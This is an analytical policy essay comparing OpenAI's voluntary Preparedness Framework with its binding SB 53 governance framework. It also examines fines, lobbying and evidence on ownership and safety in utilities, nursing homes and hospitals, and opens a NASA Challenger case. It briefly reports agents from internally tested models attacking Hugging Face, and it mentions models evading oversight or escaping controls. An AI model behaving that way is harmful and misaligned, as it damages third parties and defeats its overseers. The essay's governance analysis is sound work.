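| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with outside testers if it thinks this is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Internal use | Covers significant agents used only inside the company | Covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight |
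| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Names the legally responsible companies and refers readers to the older document for details |
| Smallest harm named | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |

The most serious difference is that the newer document has no halt. Both documents describe the highest level of hacking ability in nearly the same words, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model at that level triggers a halt under the older document, while under the newer one OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could infer that a model with unacceptable risks may not be developed further, but OpenAI explicitly rules out only deploying it. The European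 Code fills some of the gap, since its signatories have agreed to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable.

The promise of a voluntary halt was also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could end a halt by writing a new standard. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, without publishing a new edition of the Preparedness Framework. *Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have had a standard ready. OpenAI could answer that the promise required it to specify safeguards, and that it did so in its announcements. But OpenAI had paused some training in August, as the framework led outsiders to expect, so the promise may have had some effect even though no one could enforce it.

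The critics make too much of OpenAI's change from "will" to "may" on outside testing. The earlier promise was already easy to avoid, because OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a release needed outside testing and whether good testers were available. The change matters more in Europe, where a signatory of the Code may go without outside evaluators only for reasons the Code lists.

The difference over internal use matters more in practice, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI applies the governance framework mainly to models it has released. The framework's exception for models that evade oversight might cover what those agents did, but the wording "in some cases" lets OpenAI dispute whether it applied. The older document requires safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with High hacking ability, one level below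 Critical, before OpenAI uses that model internally on a large scale.

The critics are correct that the binding text no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. But the group never made the final decision, because under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. Even if a court had enforced every sentence of the framework, the chief executive would still have made the final decision, subject to the board.

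The binding governance framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in other respects. Under it, OpenAI has to consider much smaller disasters, although the wording mentions only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI also has to address manipulation, which it had removed from the Preparedness Framework, and loss of control in general, which it had previously treated mostly as a subject for research. However, it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and doubts that tests before release are the best way to deal with it. The governance framework omits a clause in the Preparedness Framework that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must also explain material changes to the governance framework within 30 days, whereas it can leave the Preparedness Framework out of date indefinitely.

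When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. This is a reasonable way to organise compliance, since the statutes use their own definitions and computing thresholds, and California and Europe both call for a document that covers the subjects they specify. But it is also what one would expect given the incentive, because OpenAI has put its most demanding promise, to stop, in the document that regulators cannot directly enforce. That doesn't prove that its lawyers separated the documents for this reason.

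The Preparedness Framework still has some legal weight. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, and ordinary consumer law forbids misleading claims. If OpenAI told the public that it halts development at the Critical level and secretly carried on, a prosecutor could accuse it of deception. Deception is harder to prove than a breach of a binding framework, because the prosecutor has to show that the statement was misleading, not just that the company later changed its mind.

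### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Before it published the second framework, OpenAI already had reason to worry about disputes over wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that, as a precaution, it treated as having High hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53 because OpenAI had not followed its own published plan. The group argued that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against a misbehaving model that the Preparedness Framework requires at that level.

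OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said its tests and experts had not found this combination in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

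The framework's text partly supports both readings. The phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the column on the danger, where OpenAI explains how a skilled hacking model might escape its controls. The requirement in the column on safeguards has no such condition. A separate table calls for a report on safeguards against misbehaviour whenever a model reaches High in any category, but its heading describes this as a "potential response". The watchdog's reading fits the wording better, but OpenAI's fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't act for long on its own is less likely to cause a disaster by itself.

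The requirement also applies only to large-scale internal deployment. To prove a breach, an enforcer would have to show how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, which outsiders don't know. No official finding on the complaint has been made public, so it remains an allegation.

The same complaint would be much harder to make under the governance framework, which describes the equivalent level of hacking ability but promises only "appropriate" measures rather than a specific safeguard. This resembles the harmful case in the illustration, where a legal dispute over an unclear promise gives the developer a reason to withdraw it. Three months after the complaint, OpenAI published a less specific promise rather than clarifying the original, though it needed a document for the new laws whether or not anyone had complained.

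### Other developers

Anthropic also separates its legal framework from its voluntary policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Because that promise was in a separate document, Anthropic apparently did not have to change the framework that California could enforce.

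Anthropic's compliance framework is broader than its Responsible Scaling Policy in at least one respect. It covers cyberattacks, for which the policy had no formal threshold at the time. As with OpenAI, the law seems to have widened the list of dangers the developer must discuss, while the promise to stop remains outside the compliance framework. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Google, Meta and xAI would make a better test, since none of them has a charter that might lead it to promise more than the law requires.

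Such a pattern has an innocent explanation. A company can know in advance that it will test for hacking ability, but it can't know what it will want to do about a model nobody has built, so it will more readily bind itself to the test. Unfortunately, the public most needs a firm commitment for the situation that is hardest to foresee.

### Thirteen minutes of sales

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $76,000 a minute. At that rate, it would bring in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 in about 13 minutes, and New York's largest fine for a repeat violation in about 39 minutes. A European fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

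Suppose a promised test would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise the developer's revenue by 2 per cent. Skipping the test would save the developer about $15 million. A developer that weighed only the fine against this saving would skip the test in California even if it were certain to be caught. In Europe, it would run the test if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above about 1.3 per cent.

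The real cost in California can be much higher because the penalty applies per violation and the statute does not explain how to count violations. If a company breaks one promise about each of ten models, an attorney general might claim $10 million, and might try for more by counting each day or each missing safeguard separately. Reaching the European maximum this way would take 1,200 violations, which a prosecutor could reach only with a very expansive method of counting.

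Restrictions on how a developer operates can cost it more than fines. SB 53 provides for penalties, but an attorney general can use other laws to ask a judge to change how a company works, as Bonta is doing in his suit over OpenAI's testing. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a quarter of it from Europe, would lose about $27 million a day if it had to withdraw from Europe entirely. After six or seven weeks, it would have lost more than the maximum fine.

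The risk to its reputation is probably a developer's strongest reason to follow its own safety plan. Rivals could cite an official finding of a breach to customers, lawyers could use it in suits over accidents, and it would embarrass the executives who approved the release. But the damage depends on somebody discovering the breach. The attorney general has to understand a technical document, obtain internal records and commit scarce staff time to win at most $1 million per violation. An employee with access to the records may be the best source, which makes whistleblower protection more important than the size of the fine.

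### Developers' influence on the rules

Amendments weakened SB 53 before it became law. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, that reduces the maximum fine from about 2 hours and 11 minutes of sales to 13 minutes. The amendments also kept assessments of internal models confidential. The legislative analysis that lists these changes does not identify who requested them.

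Developers tried to influence the outcome. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill the following month. Anthropic probably gave up little by endorsing it, since the company already published a safety policy and would gain if the law made its competitors do the same.

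OpenAI now supports a national law. Its June 2026 paper, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, proposes a federal framework based on the agreement emerging among state safety laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reads this as a plan to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill from Illinois into federal law. That would require developers across the country to follow their published safety plans, but it would also give them all an incentive to promise less. If the federal law stopped states from adding their own rules, California could not later fix this incentive by setting minimum promises.

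OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, donated $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules which "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave another $50 million between them. The Brockmans' donation alone was 25 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

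OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had given the money personally, not on behalf of the company. Reuters notes a report in *The New York Times* that the couple withdrew from a pledge of another $25 million. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI does not mean opposing regulation, and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group, thinks some industry leaders claim to support regulation only because they can see where public opinion is heading.

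OpenAI's answer settles whose money it was, but Brockman, the company's president, still has a conflict of interest because his wealth depends partly on a business that strict rules could slow down. A director required to put the mission first on safety issues could ask whether Brockman's politics serve that mission. However, the restructuring agreement doesn't clearly cover lobbying, let alone private donations.

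Anthropic has spent at least $40 million through Public First Action, a group that opposes federal laws that would override state laws. This spending is better evidence that Anthropic prefers regulation than a blog post would be. It may still serve Anthropic's commercial interests, because a company that markets itself as careful loses less than its rivals when regulation requires caution.

### Whether a small enforceable promise is worth more

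Defenders of SB 53 can accept everything the critics say about OpenAI's two documents and still prefer the law. The promise to halt was the most ambitious one AI developers made, but the leading developers have already backed away from it. Promises to publish test results, report certain incidents and explain any change of plan are modest, but under the law a developer can't quietly drop them when business is bad. The law also helps most with developers that would otherwise have published nothing, and raising the standards of the worst developer may prevent more harm than an excellent plan from the best one.

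OpenAI has not withdrawn its Preparedness Framework either, so for now the public has both the ambitious voluntary document and the modest binding one. The law would have made things worse only if it had caused the voluntary document to lose influence, for instance because staff came to regard the binding one as the real rule. There is some sign of neglect, since by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework for 17 months. But it had already gone more than a year without an update when the binding document appeared, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

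OpenAI also appears to do more than the law requires. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which neither California nor OpenAI's binding framework specifically imposed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days after Bonta sued, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. The aftermath of the July attack explains these measures better than the threat of a $1 million fine does.

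But these practices show a gap in the law. OpenAI described them in a blog post, so it can change them without the justification it would owe for a material change to its governance framework. Even in the post, OpenAI writes only that its safety group and the Foundation's committee "may" review its decisions. If OpenAI added the practices to the framework, California could hold it to them next year, when memories of the attack have faded and a competitor may be ahead. The law gives OpenAI no reason to add them, and the prospect of enforcement is a small reason not to.

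The European approach handles this better, at least in principle, because developers can't avoid outside evaluation or the judgment on acceptable risk by leaving them out of their plans. They can still interpret both requirements in their own favor, and the Commission has had the power to fine them for only a few months. California could get some of the same benefit by adding two or three specific duties to SB 53, such as requiring safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI has already written that rule, so a legal duty to follow it would constrain the company little unless it expects to want an exception.

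## Ownership and safety in power plants, water systems and nursing homes

Nine AI developers are too few to separate the effect of a charter from the effects of money, founders and luck. But the United States has thousands of power plants, hospitals, water utilities and nursing homes, and those in the same industry do much the same work under different types of owner. Some belong to governments or charities, some to ordinary companies, and some to investment funds that want quick returns. Comparing them shows what can happen to safety when the profit motive is absent, moderate or strong.

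### Why a fine matters less to a city than to a company

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, predict that public agencies will break environmental rules more often than private firms, even though a city that runs its own power plant has no shareholders to enrich by neglecting pollution controls. Their first reason is that public agencies have more trouble raising the money to comply. A new filter costs a public plant as much as a private one, but a private owner can usually pass the cost on to customers, because its competitors need the same filter or because the commission that sets its prices allows the increase. A public manager has to ask elected officials for the money, and they may have to defend higher bills or taxes to voters.

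A public agency also loses less than a private company when it breaks the rules. It doesn't lose shareholders or, usually, customers, and it has a better chance of winning relief from a court or legislature. In the 1970s, for example, the Tennessee Valley Authority lost a series of disputes over whether its Tellico Dam complied with environmental law, and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

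Regulators also have weaker threats against public bodies. They can close a private company that persistently breaks the law and expect another to take its place, but they cannot close the US Navy for polluting. A fine on a city takes money from the residents the regulator is trying to protect. Regulators may sympathise with fellow public servants or depend on their services.

Small differences in enforcement can change a decision. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the fine for operating without it is $4 million (both figures are invented). A private plant with a 30 per cent chance of being fined faces an expected fine of $1.2 million, so it buys the filter. A public plant that is a fifth less likely to be fined faces an expected fine of $960,000, which is less than the price of the filter, so it doesn't buy one. The political difficulty of raising the money gives its manager a further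 reason not to.

### Violations at public and private facilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested their predictions with federal records. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

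The statistical models control for differences between states and years, each facility's past violations and penalties, and local income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. The air models also control for inspections and whether a facility is a major polluter. The water models also control for a utility's size, age and water source, and whether it buys water from a wholesaler.

| Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
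|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

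High-priority violators fail to meet core obligations, usually limits on pollution. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or it omits a required treatment. It commits a monitoring violation if it fails to test the water properly or report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better guide to management, because a utility that draws from a dirty river may struggle to meet health standards even if it is well managed.

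The gaps are smaller than the percentages make them sound. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, and public facilities were roughly one percentage point more likely to be in violation than similar private ones. At a typical water utility, public ownership added 0.02 health violations a year, or one every 50 years, and about one monitoring violation every five or six years.

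Compliance may also be harder for public facilities. The models account for poverty in the surrounding county, but not for the condition of a hospital's boilers or the size of its repair budget. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large air polluters instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group.

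The study also sorts facilities only into government and private, which puts a charity's hospital in the same group as a company's, so it does not compare public missions with profit. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) reports that about four in five American hospitals are nonprofits, counting those that governments run. If the hospitals in the air-pollution sample were typical, about three-quarters of the private ones had no shareholders. The hospital results are therefore better evidence about the effect of being part of the government than about the effect of giving up profit.

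The evidence of lenient enforcement is strong only for fines. Regulators were almost as likely to take some punitive action against a public air polluter as against a private one, but they were less likely to fine the public one. The difference in formal action against water utilities could easily be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro point out that their data cover nearly every relevant facility, so even a statistically insignificant gap describes what happened in those years. But that doesn't show that public ownership caused the gap or that it would recur.

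In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky cautions that the findings are not a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. Governments could instead give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply. The study can't show which remedy would work best because it doesn't follow facilities as they change owners.

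### Nuclear reactors that began selling at market prices

Utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs plus a return, whereas the new owners sold power at market prices and kept any savings. Most of the utilities were already profit-seeking companies, so the sales strengthened an existing profit motive. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

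Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to estimate how selling nuclear reactors affected their safety. Suppose dangerous events fell from ten a year to six at the reactors that utilities sold, and from ten to eight at those they kept. The method attributes only the extra fall of two to the sales, since the fall at the other reactors presumably reflects changes across the industry. This works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

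Nobody can directly observe the chance of a meltdown, so Hausman used four substitutes:

- unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, known as initiating events;
- fires;
- the regulator's more serious enforcement actions;
- workers' exposure to radiation.

All four fell at the reactors that changed owners, relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, and Hausman concludes only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the same transfers raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, so the reactors were running more without recording more safety problems.

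Hausman's explanation is that safety problems became more expensive for the owners. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit when it stands idle. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more than its running costs on each megawatt-hour (an invented margin), a 30-day shutdown costs its owner $14.4 million, on top of any repairs. The owner therefore has a strong reason to pay for maintenance that prevents shutdowns, while a utility whose regulated prices cover its costs has less to gain from it.

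Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later challenged the evidence that the sales had made reactors safer. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, they corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of research on initiating events, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai's results weaken the claim that the sales improved safety, but they don't support the original fear that the new owners would make reactors more dangerous.

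Hausman stresses that an unsafe plant loses money largely because the regulator can shut it down, and that her findings might not hold if regulation became weaker. Owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe because the law limits their liability. They also have less reason to pay for repairs at a plant that is about to close, because it has few future profits to protect. Her four measures help predict the risk of a meltdown only if the same failings cause both minor and major accidents.

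### Nursing homes with and without shareholders

Poor care rarely stops a nursing home from earning money. Residents may have dementia or be too frail to move elsewhere, and in the United States the government pays much of the bill, often at fixed rates. An owner who employs fewer nurses can therefore keep much of the saving. The models of unmeasured quality predict that owners who can take profits will cut more than those who can't.

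The largest summary of the evidence found mostly similar results. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, screened 8,827 articles and found 82 relevant studies, with data from 1965 to 2003. To avoid favouring a particular answer, they blacked out the results before choosing which studies to include. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. Most of the other studies had mixed results.

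They then pooled results for the four most common measures of quality. Nonprofit homes had about 11 per cent more or better-qualified staff, including about 25 more minutes of staff time per resident per day. They also had about six fewer cases per 1,000 residents of pressure ulcers, which are painful and usually preventable sores from lying or sitting in one position for too long. Nonprofit homes also seemed to restrain residents less often and receive fewer citations from inspectors, but those differences were not statistically significant.

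In a home with 100 residents, the extra staff time comes to 42 hours a day. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, an owner could save about $307,000 a year by cutting it. A for-profit home has to pay taxes and provide returns to shareholders, and employing fewer staff is one way to find the money.

The main objection is that nobody assigns residents to homes at random. Nonprofit homes may attract healthier people or families who visit more often, and not every study adjusted for such differences. The results also varied much more from study to study than chance would explain, and Comondore and colleagues could not explain the variation by year, country, source of data or quality of statistical adjustment. Some studies relied on data that homes reported about themselves and inspectors only partly checked.

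Price may explain some of the gap. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used compulsory quality audits of all 10,168 homes in Germany. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories but charged about 10 per cent less. Some families or public payers who know about the difference in quality may still prefer the lower price.

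Some nursing home residents can't judge the care they receive or complain about it. A Swedish study, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, cites earlier research in which for-profit homes tended to give worse care to people with dementia or no living relatives. One would expect this pattern if owners were cutting costs where they expected the fewest complaints.

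### Hospitals that became for-profit

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same hospital before and after it changes its legal form. But hospitals don't convert at random either. Many nonprofit hospitals convert after years of losses, when the alternative is to close. Care that gets worse after a conversion may already have been declining, and any improvement may come from the new owner's money rather than the new legal form.

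Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, studied 73,503 hospital admissions of older Americans between 1984 and 1995. They measured deaths in the years before and after each conversion, so they could check whether a hospital was already in decline. Mortality rose in the first two years after hospitals became for-profit, while profits rose and staffing fell. The harm was much smaller after that. They found no similar rise at hospitals that stopped being for-profit, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners was not the whole cause.

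Picone and colleagues think the new owners cut care that patients and their doctors could not easily see. A hospital that discharges a heart patient without the right drugs may save money, and if the patient dies months later, few people will blame the hospital. Their evidence is thin, because the sample included only 2,592 admissions to the 133 hospitals that became for-profit, fewer than 20 per hospital over 12 years.

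HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) describes a later study in which Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved at the converting hospitals, but mortality and standard measures of care did not change relative to the others. Ashish Jha, the study's senior author, concluded that focusing on legal form was "a distraction" from improving care, according to Harvard's *Hospitals converting to for profit status show better financial health* (2014). Matching can't account for everything that led some hospitals to convert, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

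Herpfer and colleagues tried to solve that problem by using changes in state law. Between 1990 and 2020, many states made it harder for nonprofit hospitals to convert, for instance by requiring the attorney general's approval. A struggling hospital in a strict state was therefore less likely to convert than one in a lenient state, for reasons unrelated to its own condition. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of conversion itself. Their data cover 5,064 hospitals, 509 of which became for-profit.

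After converting, hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They cut intensive-care beds for trauma, psychiatric and lung patients, who bring in less money, and performed more profitable operations. Patients became less satisfied. Emergency visits rose at nearby nonprofit hospitals, which suggests that the converted hospitals had shifted some of their least profitable patients there.

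The two recent studies disagree less than they seem to. A hospital can treat pneumonia as well as before while closing psychiatric beds, and quality measures for admitted patients don't cover the people it no longer serves. Joynt's team did find no change in the proportion of poor patients, which fits poorly with the fall in Medicaid care. But they studied Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, so they may have missed changes among younger people.

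Herpfer and colleagues' study, which was still a draft in July 2024, assumes that conversion laws affect hospitals only by preventing conversions. This is its main weakness, because a state that scrutinises hospital sales may also supervise hospitals more closely in other ways. The researchers found that the laws did not predict unrelated mergers or changes from for-profit to nonprofit status, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

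They also suggest that nonprofit hospitals provided the services they later cut partly because the government was paying them to, through lower taxes. Federal tax law had required these services in return for the hospitals' tax exemption. When the hospitals became for-profit, they lost the exemption and some public support, and their overall profitability did not improve despite the cuts. A public benefit corporation gets no tax exemption for its public purpose, so it has no similar payment to lose if it neglects that purpose.

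### Private-equity owners and deaths in nursing homes

Private-equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. Their sample included about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private-equity firms bought 1,674. Because the sample excludes nonprofit homes, the study compares stronger profit incentives with ordinary ones.

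Simply comparing patients in private-equity-owned nursing homes with patients in other homes would be misleading, because the homes admitted healthier patients after private-equity firms bought them. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so some end up in one with a private-equity owner largely because of where they live. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared these patients with similar patients who lived closer to other homes, which is a little like assigning patients to homes at random.

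They measured deaths among Medicare patients during short stays and the following 90 days. They estimated that private-equity ownership raised mortality by about 2 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points, without using distance, and by 11 per cent when using it. Those figures imply that about 15 in every 100 patients would have died anyway and that private-equity ownership added one or two more deaths. An earlier version, *Does private equity investment in healthcare benefit patients*, estimated a 10 per cent increase and 20,150 additional deaths over 12 years.

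The homes also cut the time nursing assistants spent with patients by 3 per cent. Assistants help people move, keep them clean and notice when something is wrong. The homes employed more registered nurses, who provide most of the medical treatment, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. Lower-risk patients accounted for most of the extra deaths, perhaps because they depended more on the assistants.

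The main objection is that private-equity firms choose which homes to buy. Gupta and colleagues compare the same homes before and after purchase, and find that purchased homes and other homes were on similar paths beforehand. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem. The jump from 2 to 11 per cent also depends on the assumption that living near one of these homes has no other connection with a patient's health. A smaller study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell, but it did not examine deaths.

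### Why profit seems to help in one place and hurt in another

The environmental study compares governments with all other owners, the nuclear study compares two ways of paying for electricity, and the private-equity study compares owners who want quick returns with ordinary owners. Only the nursing-home review and the hospital studies compare organisations that can distribute profits with those that can't. Although the studies compare different things, three differences between the industries explain much of the pattern.

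The first is how easily outsiders can see a safety problem. Outsiders notice when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, but a nursing home resident who waits an extra hour for help may be the only person who knows. Private-equity owners seem to have protected the more visible medical care and cut the less visible kind. Even public ratings may not help much. Homes' official star ratings fell after private-equity purchases, but earlier research had found that such ratings have little or no effect on which homes people choose.

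Who pays when safety fails also matters. An idle reactor costs its owner hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, so an owner who cares more about money also cares more about preventing shutdowns. A nursing home receives much the same payment whether or not a resident develops a pressure ulcer, so an owner who cares more about money has more reason to cut staff. Among the homes that private-equity firms bought, quality fell mainly in those with an above-median share of revenue from Medicare.

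Finally, a regulator needs a penalty that the owner wants to avoid. The nuclear regulator can stop a plant from earning anything, which works best on an owner who keeps the profits. Fines work less well on a city, because its managers neither keep the savings from breaking the rules nor pay the penalty themselves. An organisation without a profit motive may therefore take better care of things inspectors can't see, but respond less to penalties.

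### How AI developers compare

An AI developer resembles the owner of a reactor when a dangerous fault also drives customers away. A coding model that deletes a customer's files is unsafe and hard to sell, so a developer that wants more revenue will try to fix it. But the government can't close most AI developers as easily as it can close a reactor. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, a 30-day suspension of sales would cost about $3.3 billion, thousands of times the maximum fine for one violation of California's safety law. The European Commission's power over sales is closer to the nuclear regulator's.

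Reactor maintenance prevents lost sales by keeping an existing machine running, whereas further testing of a new AI model postpones sales. A stronger profit motive could therefore improve reactor maintenance but shorten AI testing. The nuclear findings apply better to the reliability of models already on sale than to the decision to release a new one.

When AI harms bystanders, its developer is more like a nursing home whose residents have no visitors. The nursing-home evidence supports a charter most strongly in this case. But unlike nonprofit nursing homes, OpenAI and Anthropic have shareholders, so they may behave more like for-profit homes with unusual boards.

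The private-equity study suggests that financing matters as well as legal form. Quality fell mainly in nursing homes with larger financial liabilities, and interest payments more than tripled after the purchases. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power could create similar financial pressure in a bad year, even though they are not loans.

Governments that rely on AI developers' models or taxes may also hesitate to punish them, even though the developers are not public agencies. This dependence can weaken enforcement without preventing it. California has sued OpenAI, and public power plants and hospitals still received many fines, though fewer than private ones.

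Catastrophic risk is the hardest to compare. Nursing homes and water utilities fail often enough for researchers to count the failures, but they rarely cause disasters on the scale that AI developers warn about. Nuclear reactors could cause such disasters, but Hausman had to rely on smaller events, which may have different causes from a disaster. An owner who prevents every fault that interrupts sales could still overlook a rare fault that has never cost anyone money.

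## NASA's shuttle programme and proposals for state-run AI development

Public power plants and water utilities break environmental rules slightly more often than private ones, but few of those violations kill anyone. NASA had much stronger reasons to be careful. It had no shareholders, its staff knew the astronauts personally, and its procedures required managers to certify that each flight was ready. It still lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing seven people each time. In both cases, engineers had raised concerns about the fault that destroyed the shuttle. Some writers now want the government to run or direct AI development, partly to remove the profit motive, but NASA's record suggests that other pressures might take its place.

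### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a private contractor, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. From December 1982, NASA classed these joints as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. Hot gas damaged the seals on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. These figures come from the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident in 1986.

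In April 1985, gas also damaged a joint in a booster's nozzle. Engineers had expected the gas to erode the main O-ring by at most 0.070 inches, but it eroded the ring by 0.171 inches. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, a formal warning serious enough to justify not flying. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The officials in charge of the whole shuttle programme did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

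On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected boosters after previous launches, admitted he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that the new limit might delay the launch until April.

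Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had presented the advice against launching, but he joined the other managers in approving the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight.

Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe, but that night he and his colleagues had tried and failed to prove that this one was unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that they could not have proved that all six joints would fail, because five of them held. If managers launch unless someone can prove the danger, they will launch when the evidence is uncertain.

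### Who could have stopped the launch

Mulloy reported to Stanley Reinartz, who reported to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager in Houston. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore in Washington. Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, but only to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the matter was for his own level to decide and had been settled. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched in such cold if he had known.

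Nobody invited safety staff to the teleconference. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. NASA's field centres had more safety staff, but at Marshall their director reported to the executive who oversaw the hardware's development, so any objection he raised would have called his own superior's work into question.

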